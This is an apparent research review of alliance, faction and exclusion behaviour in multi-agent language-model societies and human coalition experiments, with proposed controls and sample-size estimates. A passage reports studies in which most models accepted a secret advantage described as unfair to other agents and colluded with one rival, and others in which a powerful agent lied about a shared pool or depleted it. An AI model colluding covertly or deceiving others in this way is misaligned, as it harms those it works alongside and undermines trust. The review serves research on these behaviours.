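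In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be a good player who could detect evil ones. An evil teammate whose power would still work after its death suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player in the game, and the evil team won.

The teammate's sacrifice was sophisticated coordination, but it isn't evidence of the kind of loyalty that matters in alliances. The two players shared a victory condition, so the teammate could still win after sacrificing itself, whereas a player that does this in an elimination game loses. The teammates were also copies of one model, which may make it easier for them to predict each other. Testing teams of different models would show how much that helped.

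Weaker models can fail to protect even an assigned partner. In the version of Werewolves that He and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini never voted against its fellow Werewolf, while Qwen3-1.7B did so with 36% of its votes. Voting together helps the villagers only if they target a Werewolf. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini cast 77% of their votes for a Werewolf, compared with 39% expected by chance and 16% for those played by Qwen3-1.7B.

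*Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) measures unity with the entropy of votes, which rises as votes spread out. In a five-player game with one spy, the other four players' votes have an entropy of 0 bits if they all agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two targets, and 2 bits if they all choose differently. Entropy is a convenient summary of one vote, but it doesn't show who votes with whom. It would stay at 1 bit even if two pairs voting for different targets swapped members every round.

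Low entropy doesn't require much coordination either, especially when one model plays all the non-spies, as in this measurement. He and colleagues give an example from Insider, where players try to identify someone who secretly knows a word. One copy of Qwen3-1.7B accused a player, and the others repeated the accusation word for word. They voted almost unanimously without negotiating, and perhaps with hardly any reasoning.

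### A game built around betrayal

So Long Sucker would be a good game for studying how alliances form and end. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented it in 1950 to express Nash and Shubik's belief that people always look out for themselves, according to *So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024). Four players place coloured chips on piles, capture piles and decide who moves next. They can make any deals they like, but only the last survivor wins, so they need allies they will eventually have to betray.

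Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained reinforcement learners on a version of the game without negotiation. The agents earned about half of the maximum reward, but this is little evidence of alliances or even of winning, because the formula given in the paper rewards legal moves and penalizes illegal ones. Under it, an average game of 61 steps with no illegal moves would earn about 190 points, close to the stated maximum of 200, whoever won. The best agents averaged 108, so they still had trouble following the rules.

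Hobbyists have also had language models play So Long Sucker as a test of deception. A useful study would log every deal and check it against later moves, as researchers have done in Diplomacy. It would also measure how long each alliance lasted, who ended it, and whether that player went on to win more often than the partner it left. Counting betrayals would reveal little, because every alliance in the game has to end.

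## Identifying factions in large societies of language-model agents

Seven players in an elimination game make 21 pairs, so a researcher can check each pair's votes by hand. A society of 500 agents has 124,750 pairs, many of which may never interact. Researchers usually draw a network of who deals with whom and have a program divide it into groups. These programs find groups in almost any network, even a random one, so the harder task is deciding whether a group is a faction.

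A faction is a set of agents who favour one another in exchange, voting or defence more than their location, shared prompt or shared model would explain. Similar opinions or behaviour are not enough to identify one, because agents who agree may never help each other, and agents who imitate their neighbours will act alike whoever those neighbours are.

Suppose researchers record every chance that members of a suspected faction had to give food to another agent.

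| Possible recipient | Chances to help | Times they helped |
|---|---|---|
| Member nearby | 80 | 24 |
| Member far away | 20 | 1 |
| Outsider nearby | 20 | 6 |
| Outsider far away | 80 | 4 |

Members helped each other 25% of the time and outsiders 10% of the time because members lived close together, not because they favoured each other. They took 30% of their chances to help someone nearby and 5% of their chances to help someone far away, whether or not the recipient was a member. Researchers can make the same comparison for agents that share a prompt or a model.

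### Donations among five agents

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) studies a society too small to contain a large faction, but it records behaviour relevant to identifying one. The five agents run on five different models. They use energy to generate text, and larger models use more for the same amount. They earn energy by answering exam questions, and an agent that runs out stops playing unless another agent donates some. There were 30 rounds and five runs per condition.

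Agents told to maximize their own energy made no donations in the main experiment. When agents were told to maximize the group's total energy, one small model spent 29% of its actions on donations. The two largest models received 59 donations over the five runs, while no other agent received more than three.

The two large models may have received help because they were the agents most in need, rather than because they were favourites, since both ran out of energy in every run. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out and none donated. The help also wasn't mutual, because the largest model received 31 donations and made none. A better test for factions would have two agents run out at once, with a donor able to rescue only one.

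### One ruler over nine agents

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) had nine copies of GPT-3.5 compete for food and land. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. It could farm, trade, rob or donate. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If the victim conceded, the robber permanently became its superior, and could take its property but was supposed to protect it from others. Any agents that already obeyed the victim came under the new superior too.

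In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler. The table shows averages over 85 runs, including those with altered settings.

| Share of all actions | Before there was one ruler | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Dai and colleagues compare this to Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. In their 2025 survey, *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues summarize the result as agents gradually learning to cooperate and form a social contract.

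That summary leaves out how much the rules contributed. Each submission reduces the number of independent agents by one, and a subordinate can never leave, so eight submissions leave nine agents with one ruler. The agents did choose when to submit, and with only one day of memory they took over 90 days on average to reach a single ruler. But two rival camps could last only if neither leader ever submitted to the other.

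The rules also forbid subordinates from resisting a superior's robbery, which explains part of the fall in resistance. None of the four actions lets a superior defend anyone, so the experiment can't show whether rulers kept their side of the bargain.

The period before the single ruler emerges is more relevant to factions, because several small hierarchies can exist at once. If agents robbed members of their own hierarchy less often than outsiders, or accepted more of their trades, that would be evidence of a faction. Dai and colleagues report these rates only for the society as a whole.

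### Towns, priests and manifestos

The company Altera ran much larger societies in the video game Minecraft for *Project Sid* (2024). In one simulation, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for four hours. A language model then scored each agent's feelings about the others from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). Feelings were mostly mutual, and introverts had fewer connections. The scores show who liked whom, but Altera didn't report whether agents who liked each other also shared more resources.

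In a smaller experiment, feelings did affect favours. A chef with limited food gave it mainly to the characters who it thought valued the chef most. A faction might begin this way, although the researchers had assigned the characters' feelings towards the chef.

Altera's best-known result is the spread of a religion among 500 agents, 200 of them in six towns and the rest in the countryside. The researchers placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, in one town and strongly motivated them to convert others. An agent counted as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "Pasta" or "Spaghetti". The number of converts was still rising after two hours.

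This is weak evidence of a religious faction. An agent that said it didn't believe in the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a convert, and converts could never lose that status, so the total couldn't fall. The result also comes from a single run, and Altera didn't measure whether converts helped each other.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab, agents have more ways to act as a faction. They live on a grid, need energy to survive, and can give energy to their neighbours or steal it. They can also reproduce and leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read. In one run, a series of artifacts contained orders for everyone to report to "command hubs", while others contained calls for independence. A single agent could have written all the artifacts on each side, so they don't show that there were two factions, even though they read like a conflict between them.

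The researchers also examined how agents interacted and formed communities. Location could explain much of which community an agent belongs to, because agents can talk only to others they can see and usually have to stand on an artifact's square to read it. Offspring inherit their parents' personality traits with small changes, so relatives may behave alike because they have similar prompts. Transfers and thefts of energy would be better evidence of a faction than shared messages or artifacts.

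Some simulations build the groups into the rules. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), a program sorts agents into communities at the start of each round, based on how strongly they identify with one another. These communities determine the scope of negotiation and production. Agents in such a society could deal mostly with their own community even if they didn't prefer its members.

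### Groups on a social network for agents

*MoltNet* (2026) covers a much larger population, 148,000 agents over one month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on outsiders, but showed little emotional reciprocity.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared Moltbook's network with random ones in which each agent had the same number of links. The real network divided more clearly into communities than the random ones but had fewer reciprocal links. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with, and attributed changes in their posts to their underlying model or initial prompt.

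Moltbook therefore has communities, but these studies give little reason to call them factions. Agents interested in the same subject would post in the same places even if they had no commitments to each other.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use a stronger word, "tribe", for similar behaviour. Their agents decided independently whether to request a unit of a limited resource, and the paper describes three types of tribe: aggressive (27.3%), conservative (24.7%) and opportunistic (48.1%). But acting alike doesn't show that agents help each other, and two aggressive agents compete for the same units.

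### Agreement without an alliance

Large groups can also reach complete agreement when nobody has an ally. The best evidence is De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026). They describe the experiment in detail in their preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024).

Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions, chosen at random. The program repeatedly picks an agent, shows it everyone else's current opinion and asks it to choose again. If $m$ is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability of choosing the first is approximately

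$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right].$$

The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so $m$ is 0.2. An agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time if β is 1, and 83% of the time if β is 4. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. For all agents to agree within a reasonable time, β must be about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

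For most models, β falls as the group grows, and beyond a certain size agreement becomes very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the limit rose steeply with capability, so current models may well agree in larger groups.

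The preprint also describes 150 agents splitting into smaller "cohesive" groups, but the researchers imposed these splits. Whenever a group still disagreed, they divided it by its members' opinions. The agents had nothing to exchange and no reason to care who else was in their group.

The formula suggests a way to tell majority-following from a faction. The formula depends only on how many agents hold each opinion, so swapping the agents' names should make no difference if they are following the majority. A member of a faction would sometimes side with a few allies against a larger number of strangers.

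### The PIMMUR critique

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues more broadly that many apparent social behaviours come from the experiment's design. It sets out six criteria for simulations that claim to resemble human society and applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. The last column covers ten studies of open-ended agent societies, the category most relevant to factions. The percentages exclude studies with missing information.

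| Criterion | What it requires | All studies | Open-ended societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents carry information between rounds | 83.5% | 100% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the result | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Models can't identify what the experiment is testing | 37.7% | 87.5% |
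| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | 36.1% | 0% |

Overall, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one criterion, and only 14 studies met all six.

The researchers also reran five experiments under stricter conditions. In one, agents had originally been told to show confirmation bias, and false news spread among them. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In another, agents had followed the majority after reading how many others chose each answer. They followed it less when they had to infer opinions from a discussion, so De Marzo and colleagues' agents might also follow the majority less if they had to talk.

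The rerun most relevant to factions tested whether friendships and hostilities become balanced. A group of three agents, or triad, is balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two are friends with a common enemy. In the original design, agents were told about all the relationships, and 60.7% of triads were balanced. When agents had to infer relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. Agents often stayed friends with two others who were enemies of each other, which would make it hard for a society to divide into opposing camps.

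Even the original result may not show a preference for balance. Five of the eight possible combinations of friends and enemies are balanced, so tossing a coin for each pair would produce 62.5%. (This assumes that friendship is always mutual. Otherwise the chance rate would be lower.)

The audit has weaknesses of its own. It used language models to judge whether instructions steered the agents, and their answers differed widely. GPT-5.6 classified 28.0% of the studies as free of steering, compared with 73.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers also chose the five studies they reran from those that broke at least one criterion, so the reruns were not a random sample. One of the five, about how social networks grow, gave much the same result under the stricter conditions.

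Dai and colleagues answer a similar criticism of social simulations by presenting theirs as a "structurally Hobbesian" thought experiment that makes no direct claims about human societies. The PIMMUR paper itself exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. Researchers can therefore claim that agents formed a faction without showing that the result matches human data. But if the instructions or rules produced the groups, as they largely did in *Artificial Leviathan*, researchers shouldn't claim that the agents chose them.

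### Controls for a faction claim

| Control | What to do | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled identities | Replay the same request under an ally's name and a stranger's | Agents respond to the request, whoever makes it |
| Neutral prompts | Remove group names, loyalties and instructions to cooperate or compete | Agents follow the experimenter's suggestion |
| Mixed models | Give each model a similar mix of places and roles | Copies of one model behave alike |
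| Repeated runs | Start again with new random positions and empty memories | One early accident shaped the whole society |
| Random grouping | Apply the same group-finding program to shuffled data | The program finds groups in noise |

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how to separate the effects of agents' visible labels from those of their underlying models. It builds a network that links agents according to how often they made matching decisions after one contacted the other. A program finds communities in this network, and a score measures how closely those communities match the agents' labels and, separately, their models. A network used to identify factions should record help instead of agreement, since agents can agree without helping each other.

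*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) used a simple random baseline, comparing the size of the largest group with what agents moving at random would produce. Llama 3 8B formed larger groups in every type of network tested. To identify factions, a random comparison should also keep each agent's location and number of contacts fixed. Researchers could find the groups in the first half of a run and measure favouritism in the second, so that they don't use the same favours both to define a group and to show that it exists.

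Repeated runs matter because agents in one society influence each other, so the 500 agents in Altera's religion experiment amount to one observation of how a society develops. Researchers should also vary the number of agents. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, who studies how agents' behaviour changes with group size, says the size at which it changes depends on the model and the decision.

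Researchers could do some of this work without new simulations, because Cognizant AI Lab has released the *TerraLingua* data. They could check whether agents gave more energy to members of their own community, and stole less from them, than they did with outsiders who were just as close.

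## Finding out who is left out, the strongest or the weakest

When some players ally, others are usually left out. Which ones depends heavily on the rules.

If only the last survivor wins, each player should attack the strongest opponent, because that opponent is the biggest threat later. If any winning coalition gets the same prize, players should prefer the partner who has enough votes and will accept the smallest share, often a weak one. If a group's output depends on its members' skills and is split equally, the weakest risk being left out. For example, if three workers produce 6, 4 and 1 units, the two best get 5 each without the third but only 3.7 each with it. If each worker kept what it produced, the others would have no reason to drop the weakest.

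### A three-way duel

The clearest case for attacking the strongest is a three-way duel, or truel. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral consider players A, B and C, who hit their targets with probabilities 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Each turn, a randomly chosen survivor fires at one opponent, and the last survivor wins.

Each player does best by firing at its strongest opponent, so A aims at B, while B and C both aim at A. Nobody aims at C until one of the others is gone. A is the first to go with probability 1.3/2.3, or 57%, and B with probability 1/2.3, or 43%. In the duel that follows, each survivor's chance of winning is proportional to its accuracy. Hence

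$$P_A=\frac{1}{2.3}\times\frac{1}{1.5}=0.290,\qquad P_B=\frac{1.3}{2.3}\times\frac{0.8}{1.3}=0.348,$$

and C wins the remaining 36.2% of the time. The weakest player does best and the strongest does worst.

If everyone picked targets at random, A would win 43.5% of the time, B 34.8% and C 21.7%. When everyone aims at their strongest opponent instead, A's chance of winning falls by 14.5 percentage points and C's rises by the same amount. B has more reason than C to aim this way. B would lose 6 points by aiming at C instead of A, while C would lose only about 1 point by aiming at B, so an agent in C's position that fires at B is making at most a small mistake.

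The weakest player doesn't always have the best chance of winning. When the players' accuracies are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, Toral and Amengual's formulas in *Distribution of winners in truel games* give A, the strongest player, a 49% chance of winning, even though both opponents still aim at A. An experimenter who wants to know whom agents gang up on should therefore count how often each player is targeted, since the winner may be the player that everyone else attacked.

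The firing order matters too. If C always fires first, then B, then A, C's best move can be to miss on purpose. With the original accuracies, C wins 54% of the time by firing into the air and letting the others fight, but only 33% by firing at A.

In *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), Llama-2-70B answered a three-gunman puzzle by choosing to shoot the gunman who never missed. It reasoned that the remaining gunman would then have to shoot at the same man. But if Llama's shot hit, the remaining gunman could only shoot at Llama's gunman. This is one answer from an old model, so it is very weak evidence of how current agents would play.

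### When people avoid the strongest partner

In 1957, Vinacke and Arkoff had groups of three play a board game in which one player had a weight of 3 and the others had a weight of 2 each. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) describes the rules. On each roll of a die, every player moves the number rolled times their own weight, so the strongest player always wins unless the others ally. Allies add their weights together and agree how to divide the prize, and they can't break the alliance during that game.

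*Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (2021) reports on a three-player game in which any two players could beat the third. The strong player was in only 28.9% of the coalitions, compared with 86.5% and 85.4% for the weak players. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues tested the effect again with paid participants, using a voting game in which the players held 4, 3 and 2 votes and needed 5 to win, so any two could win together but none could win alone. The strong player was again left out more often, both in a laboratory and on two online platforms.

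The proposed explanation is that people expect a split in proportion to votes. Suppose the prize is $100 and the players have 4, 3 and 2 votes. The player with 3 votes expects $60 from a coalition with the weakest player and $43 from one with the strongest. The player with 2 votes expects $40 from a coalition with the middle player and $33 from one with the strongest. The two weaker players therefore prefer each other. Strong players did ask for more in their first offers, and weaker players tended to approach each other from the start. The strong player could avoid exclusion by asking for less, but would have to make its offer before the other two reached a deal.

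A similar voting game shows that the effect is not universal. In *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007), players had 3, 2 and 2 votes and needed 4 to win. Vinacke and Arkoff's game used the same weights, but here the strong player was in 63% of the minimal winning coalitions, close to the two thirds expected if votes made no difference. Players could not chat, the computer chose one of their proposals at random, and everyone played ten games in changing roles. Perhaps people stop treating votes as a claim to a larger share once they have seen that any two players can win, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

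The tendency to exclude someone may also change with age. When Vinacke and Gullickson gave children aged 7 and 8 weights of 4, 3 and 2, six of the ten groups of boys and four of the ten groups of girls formed at least one alliance of all three, but none of the twenty groups aged 14 to 16 did.

### When extra votes hurt

In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) found that a strong player's position can depend on when the coalition divides the prize. They had 240 people in Wuhan play in groups of four. Three players had 4 votes each, and the strong player had either 7 or 9. The extra votes didn't change which coalitions could win, because with 7 or 9 votes the strong player needed one partner for a majority, and the weak players could win without the strong player only if all three joined together.

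In some games, players agreed on a coalition and a split together. In others, they formed the coalition first and then needed more than two thirds of its votes to agree on a split. A strong player with 7 votes has 64% of the votes in a two-player coalition, so its partner can block an unfair split. With 9 votes, it has 69% and can approve a split that gives it everything. The table shows how often the strong player was in the winning coalition.

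| Strong player's votes | Split agreed at once | Split agreed later | Split agreed later, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 93% | 91% |
| 9 | 95% | 49% | 40% |

When players split the prize after forming a coalition, the two extra votes also cut the strong player's average share from 47% to 32%. Weak players had good reason to be wary, since they averaged 26% of the prize when paired with the player who had 9 votes and 33% in a coalition of three weak players. Messages didn't restore trust, and more than half of the strong players who promised a split went back on it once the coalition had formed.

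The drop from 93% to 49% is too large to be chance variation in a few games, although each condition had only two sessions, and people in the same session can influence each other. The experiment is especially useful for studying agents because it gives researchers a clear prediction to test. Extra votes should not change how often the strong player is included when agreements are binding, but should make it less often when they aren't.

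### When a new member helps the strong

Drouvelis and colleagues also found that adding a player can help an existing player. They compared three games in which players divided 120 points.

| Votes and quota | Strong player: predicted, actual | Each player with 2 votes: predicted, actual | New player: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2; quota 5 | 118, 69.5 | 1, 25.2 | |
| 3, 2, 2; quota 4 | 40, 41.4 | 40, 38.9 | |
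| 3, 2, 2, 1; quota 5 | 44.8, 52.8 | 30.4, 29.8 | 14.5, 7.6 |

In the second game, the two players with 2 votes can win without the strong player. When a fourth player joins and the quota rises to 5, those two also need the newcomer to win without it. The share of minimal winning coalitions that included the strong player rose from 63% to 85%, but its points when included hardly changed, from 64 to 66, so it earned more mainly because others needed it more often.

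The weakest player, the newcomer, was left out most often. It was in only 19 of the 126 minimal winning coalitions (15%), compared with a predicted 25%. It may have asked for little in return for its vote, but that helps a weak player only if its votes can complete a coalition, and the newcomer and the strong player together had only 4 votes, one short of the quota.

### Telling who is weak

A player can also look strong but be weak. In *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2019) gave two players a fallback of 5% of the prize and the third a fallback of 90%. In one-round games, one of the players with the 5% fallback proposed a split. Every proposal for a two-person coalition that passed left out the player with the 90% fallback, whose vote would have required a much larger share of the prize.

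In two-round games, that player was the weaker partner in the first round. If the first proposal failed, the next proposer would leave it out, so it should accept almost anything. At Caltech, 93% of the two-person coalitions that passed in the first round included that player, but at the University of California, Irvine, only 38% did. Proposers also kept less in the longer games, as they did in the same researchers' 2025 paper.

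An experiment with agents should record both how strong a player looks and how strong it is under the rules. If an agent avoids the player with the high fallback in both games, it is probably reacting to the fallback rather than to what that player would accept.

### A secret advantage shared with one rival

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied exclusion more directly in groups of four language models. One agent could accept a secret advantage and invite one rival to share it, an arrangement described to it as unfair to the other two. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted when a neutral description left out the unfairness. Several newer models showed the same pattern.

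In Cleanup, where players gather apples and need to keep a shared river clean, the total scores of players outside the alliance almost stopped rising once it began. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how equally the group's rewards were divided, with 1 as perfect equality. Equality fell from 0.937 without an alliance to 0.670 when the partners could communicate privately. If the two partners earned equal amounts, and so did the two outsiders, that would mean each partner earned about five times as much as each outsider.

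Agents often strongly favored one partner. When the advantage was private strategic advice, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of the offers it accepted, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95%. Most of these alliances never formed because Claude refused every invitation. The researchers shuffled the list of candidates, so its order can't explain the preference. GPT-4.1 may have considered Claude strong, trustworthy or easy to work with, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these reasons.

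Zeng and Rudzicz's study doesn't show whether agents prefer to exclude strong rivals or weak ones, because they didn't vary the players' strength. All the games in which alliances operated used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so outsiders might lose more or less with stronger models.

### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) varies the strength of one agent. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left.

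Across eleven models, the share of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. Payoffs became less equal, but the powerful player often hurt itself as well. As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool never lasted more than one round. The group earned an average total of $42, compared with $1,032 among equals. GPT-4o was more restrained, and its pool survived in all five runs with an honest king.

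These results show that a powerful agent can ruin a group without allying with anyone, but not whether weaker agents would unite against it, because the subordinates couldn't negotiate with each other or stop the king from taking the rest. Borah acknowledges that the game leaves out coalition formation. A simple change would be to let the three subordinates talk before each round and limit the king to $30 if they all agree.

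### A test for exclusion

To find out whether strength causes exclusion, an experimenter has to vary strength and keep everything else the same:

1. Fill every seat with copies of one model and give them neutral names.
2. Assign strength, names and seats at random in each game, and clear the agents' memories between games.
3. Save a moment when an agent is about to choose a partner or target, then replay it with the strengths of two candidates swapped.
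4. Record each choice, who made it and how strong every candidate was at the time.
5. Compare how often each player is included with the rate the game predicts.

Without random assignment, an agent might prefer the first name on the list or a model it recognizes. The analysis should also separate proposers from the players they choose, since proposers nearly always include themselves. In the game with votes of 3, 2 and 2 and a quota of 4, the predicted inclusion rate for the strong player is two thirds overall but one half when someone else proposes.

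The games of Drouvelis and colleagues would make a good set of tests because the strong player has 3 votes in every game. The table shows how often the strong player should be in a minimal winning coalition and how often it was when people played.

| Game | Prediction | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2; quota 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 2, 2; quota 4 | 67% | 63% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1; quota 5 | 75% | 85% |

The result in the first row follows from the veto, so it mainly checks that the game works. If agents included the strong player only 30% of the time in both of the other games, they would be avoiding it because it has the most votes. If they included it more often when the newcomer joined, they would be responding to how much the others needed it. Adding Ke and colleagues' two-stage game would show whether agents also avoid partners who could exploit them later. About 20 independent games per condition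 should usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 93% to 49%, but distinguishing 50% from 60% would require nearly 400.

Conquest and trading games such as Risk and Catan could be a more realistic test if the logs record the strength of every available target, not just the one chosen. In Risk, the strongest player may also have the longest borders, so others may attack it more often because they can reach it. Replaying the same position with two neighbours' armies swapped would help separate strength from location.

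Recorded choices are much better evidence of who is left out than averages or ratings. Bachrach and colleagues' strong learners earned less than their Shapley values on very unequal boards, but this could be because they were left out more often or because they accepted smaller shares. Duffy and colleagues' adjusted ratings in Diplomacy don't show which players the others attack.

There is least evidence about groups whose output depends on skill. In the human experiments above, a stronger partner never increased the prize, so those experiments can't show whether people leave out weaker partners when stronger ones would increase it. Guo, Wu and Yiu's groups of language models had different skills, but the payoffs made every agent better off alone. An experimenter could give three agents known skills, let any two or all three work together, and compare a fixed prize with one that grows with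 the members' combined skill. If the agents leave out the weakest member only when the prize depends on skill, they are probably responding to how much that member contributes. If they also do so when the prize is fixed, they may just prefer strong partners.

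## Checking how far a result carries over

An alliance between agents, or a habit of leaving out the strongest player, might depend on the particular game, model and instructions the researchers used. Before changing any of these, they need to repeat the original experiment enough times to know that the result wasn't due to chance.

### How many games are enough

In Hua and colleagues' simulation of 1914, Britain allied with France in all seven runs with GPT-4. The usual 95% interval for the true rate still runs from 59% to 100%, because a rate of 59% would produce seven out of seven 2.5% of the time ($0.59^7\approx0.025$). Raising the lower end to 90% would take about 35 runs, all ending in that alliance.

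Average shares need more games than most people would guess. In a majority game with three equal votes, theory predicts an average share of 1/3. Suppose a researcher suspects that a player with a particular label gets 0.4. The number of games needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{(0.4-1/3)^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that player's share from game to game.

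| How each game ends | Games to tell 0.4 from a predicted 1/3 | Games in each of two conditions, if both averages are estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Two players get 1/2 each | 100 | 200 |
| Proposer gets 2/3, partner 1/3 | 130 | 260 |
| One player gets everything | 400 | 800 |

A large number of votes doesn't make up for a small number of games, because votes in the same game influence each other. Suppose 100 games produce 30 votes each, and votes within a game have a correlation of 0.2. The 3,000 votes then give only as much information as 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 440, independent votes. A rate of 50% would have a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, instead of the 1.8 it would have if all 3,000 votes were independent.

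The simplest remedy is to resample whole games and recalculate the result each time. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) recorded nearly 345,000 pairs of successive moves, but estimated the uncertainty in their results by resampling the 19,161 two-player games they came from. Researchers should resample whole series of games if agents carry memories from one game to the next, and separately trained groups if the agents are reinforcement learners.

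### Six checks

| Check | What a pass looks like | Studies that usually omit it |
|---|---|---|
| New payoffs | Agents change their choices when the best choice changes, and otherwise don't | Benchmarks built on one game |
| New partners | The behaviour survives with other models or scripted players in the other seats | Self-play studies |
| New wording | Paraphrases, translations, new names and reordered options give the same result | Studies that use a single prompt |
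| New models | The effect has the same direction in other companies' models and in later releases | Large simulations that are expensive to rerun |
| Larger groups | The effect changes with group size as the researchers predicted | Three-player bargaining experiments |
| Real consequences | Agents choose the same way when something outside the game is at stake | Nearly all of them |

### New payoffs

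Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game where the best choice depends on a probability, $p$. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, they all lose their remaining units with probability $p$. If each player contributes 20 in total, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$, which is 36 when $p$ is 0.1 but only 4 when $p$ is 0.9. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when $p$ is below a half and exactly 120 when it is above.

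When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk, and four also paid when there was no risk. Several models identified the more profitable strategy in separate questions, but their payments hardly changed. A researcher who had tested only $p=0.9$ would probably have concluded that these models cooperate when it makes sense to, but they were following something close to a fixed rule.

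Changing the quota in the game with votes of 3, 2 and 2 would be a similar test for coalitions. Reinforcement learners should also play on boards they didn't train on.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best choice unchanged, so it tests whether an agent's behaviour stays the same when it should. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did this in a prisoner's dilemma in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. GPT-4o and Mistral Large both failed the test, GPT-4o by becoming more selfish as the payoffs shrank and Mistral Large by becoming less selfish.

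### New partners

Copies of one model can succeed together without responding to each other. In the shared-pool game, six players who each contribute exactly the fair share reach the target of 120 with no surplus. When Huynh, Pham and colleagues gave one seat to a model that stopped contributing in the last round, the group often missed the target. They also seated each model with five scripted players who never contributed. One player can add at most 40, so the group could not reach the target, but no model consistently contributed nothing.

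A model's cooperation can also disappear when its partner changes. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that always cooperated with each other in a prisoner's dilemma but ended up in mutual defection when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that defected. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 two-player dilemmas set in high-stakes stories, such as an arms race. Scores for reaching the best joint outcome were 6 percentage points lower on average when different models played each other than when copies of the same model did, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

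Similarity between two models may explain part of this. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 open-weight models in every combination, including each with itself, for 276 pairs. They fed the same texts to both models in a pair and measured whether texts that produced similar internal activity in one also did so in the other.

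Pairs that were more similar did better in all four cooperative games. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs gave about 66% more correct answers than the least similar. Similar pairs also earned more in a game where each player demanded part of a dollar and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than a dollar.

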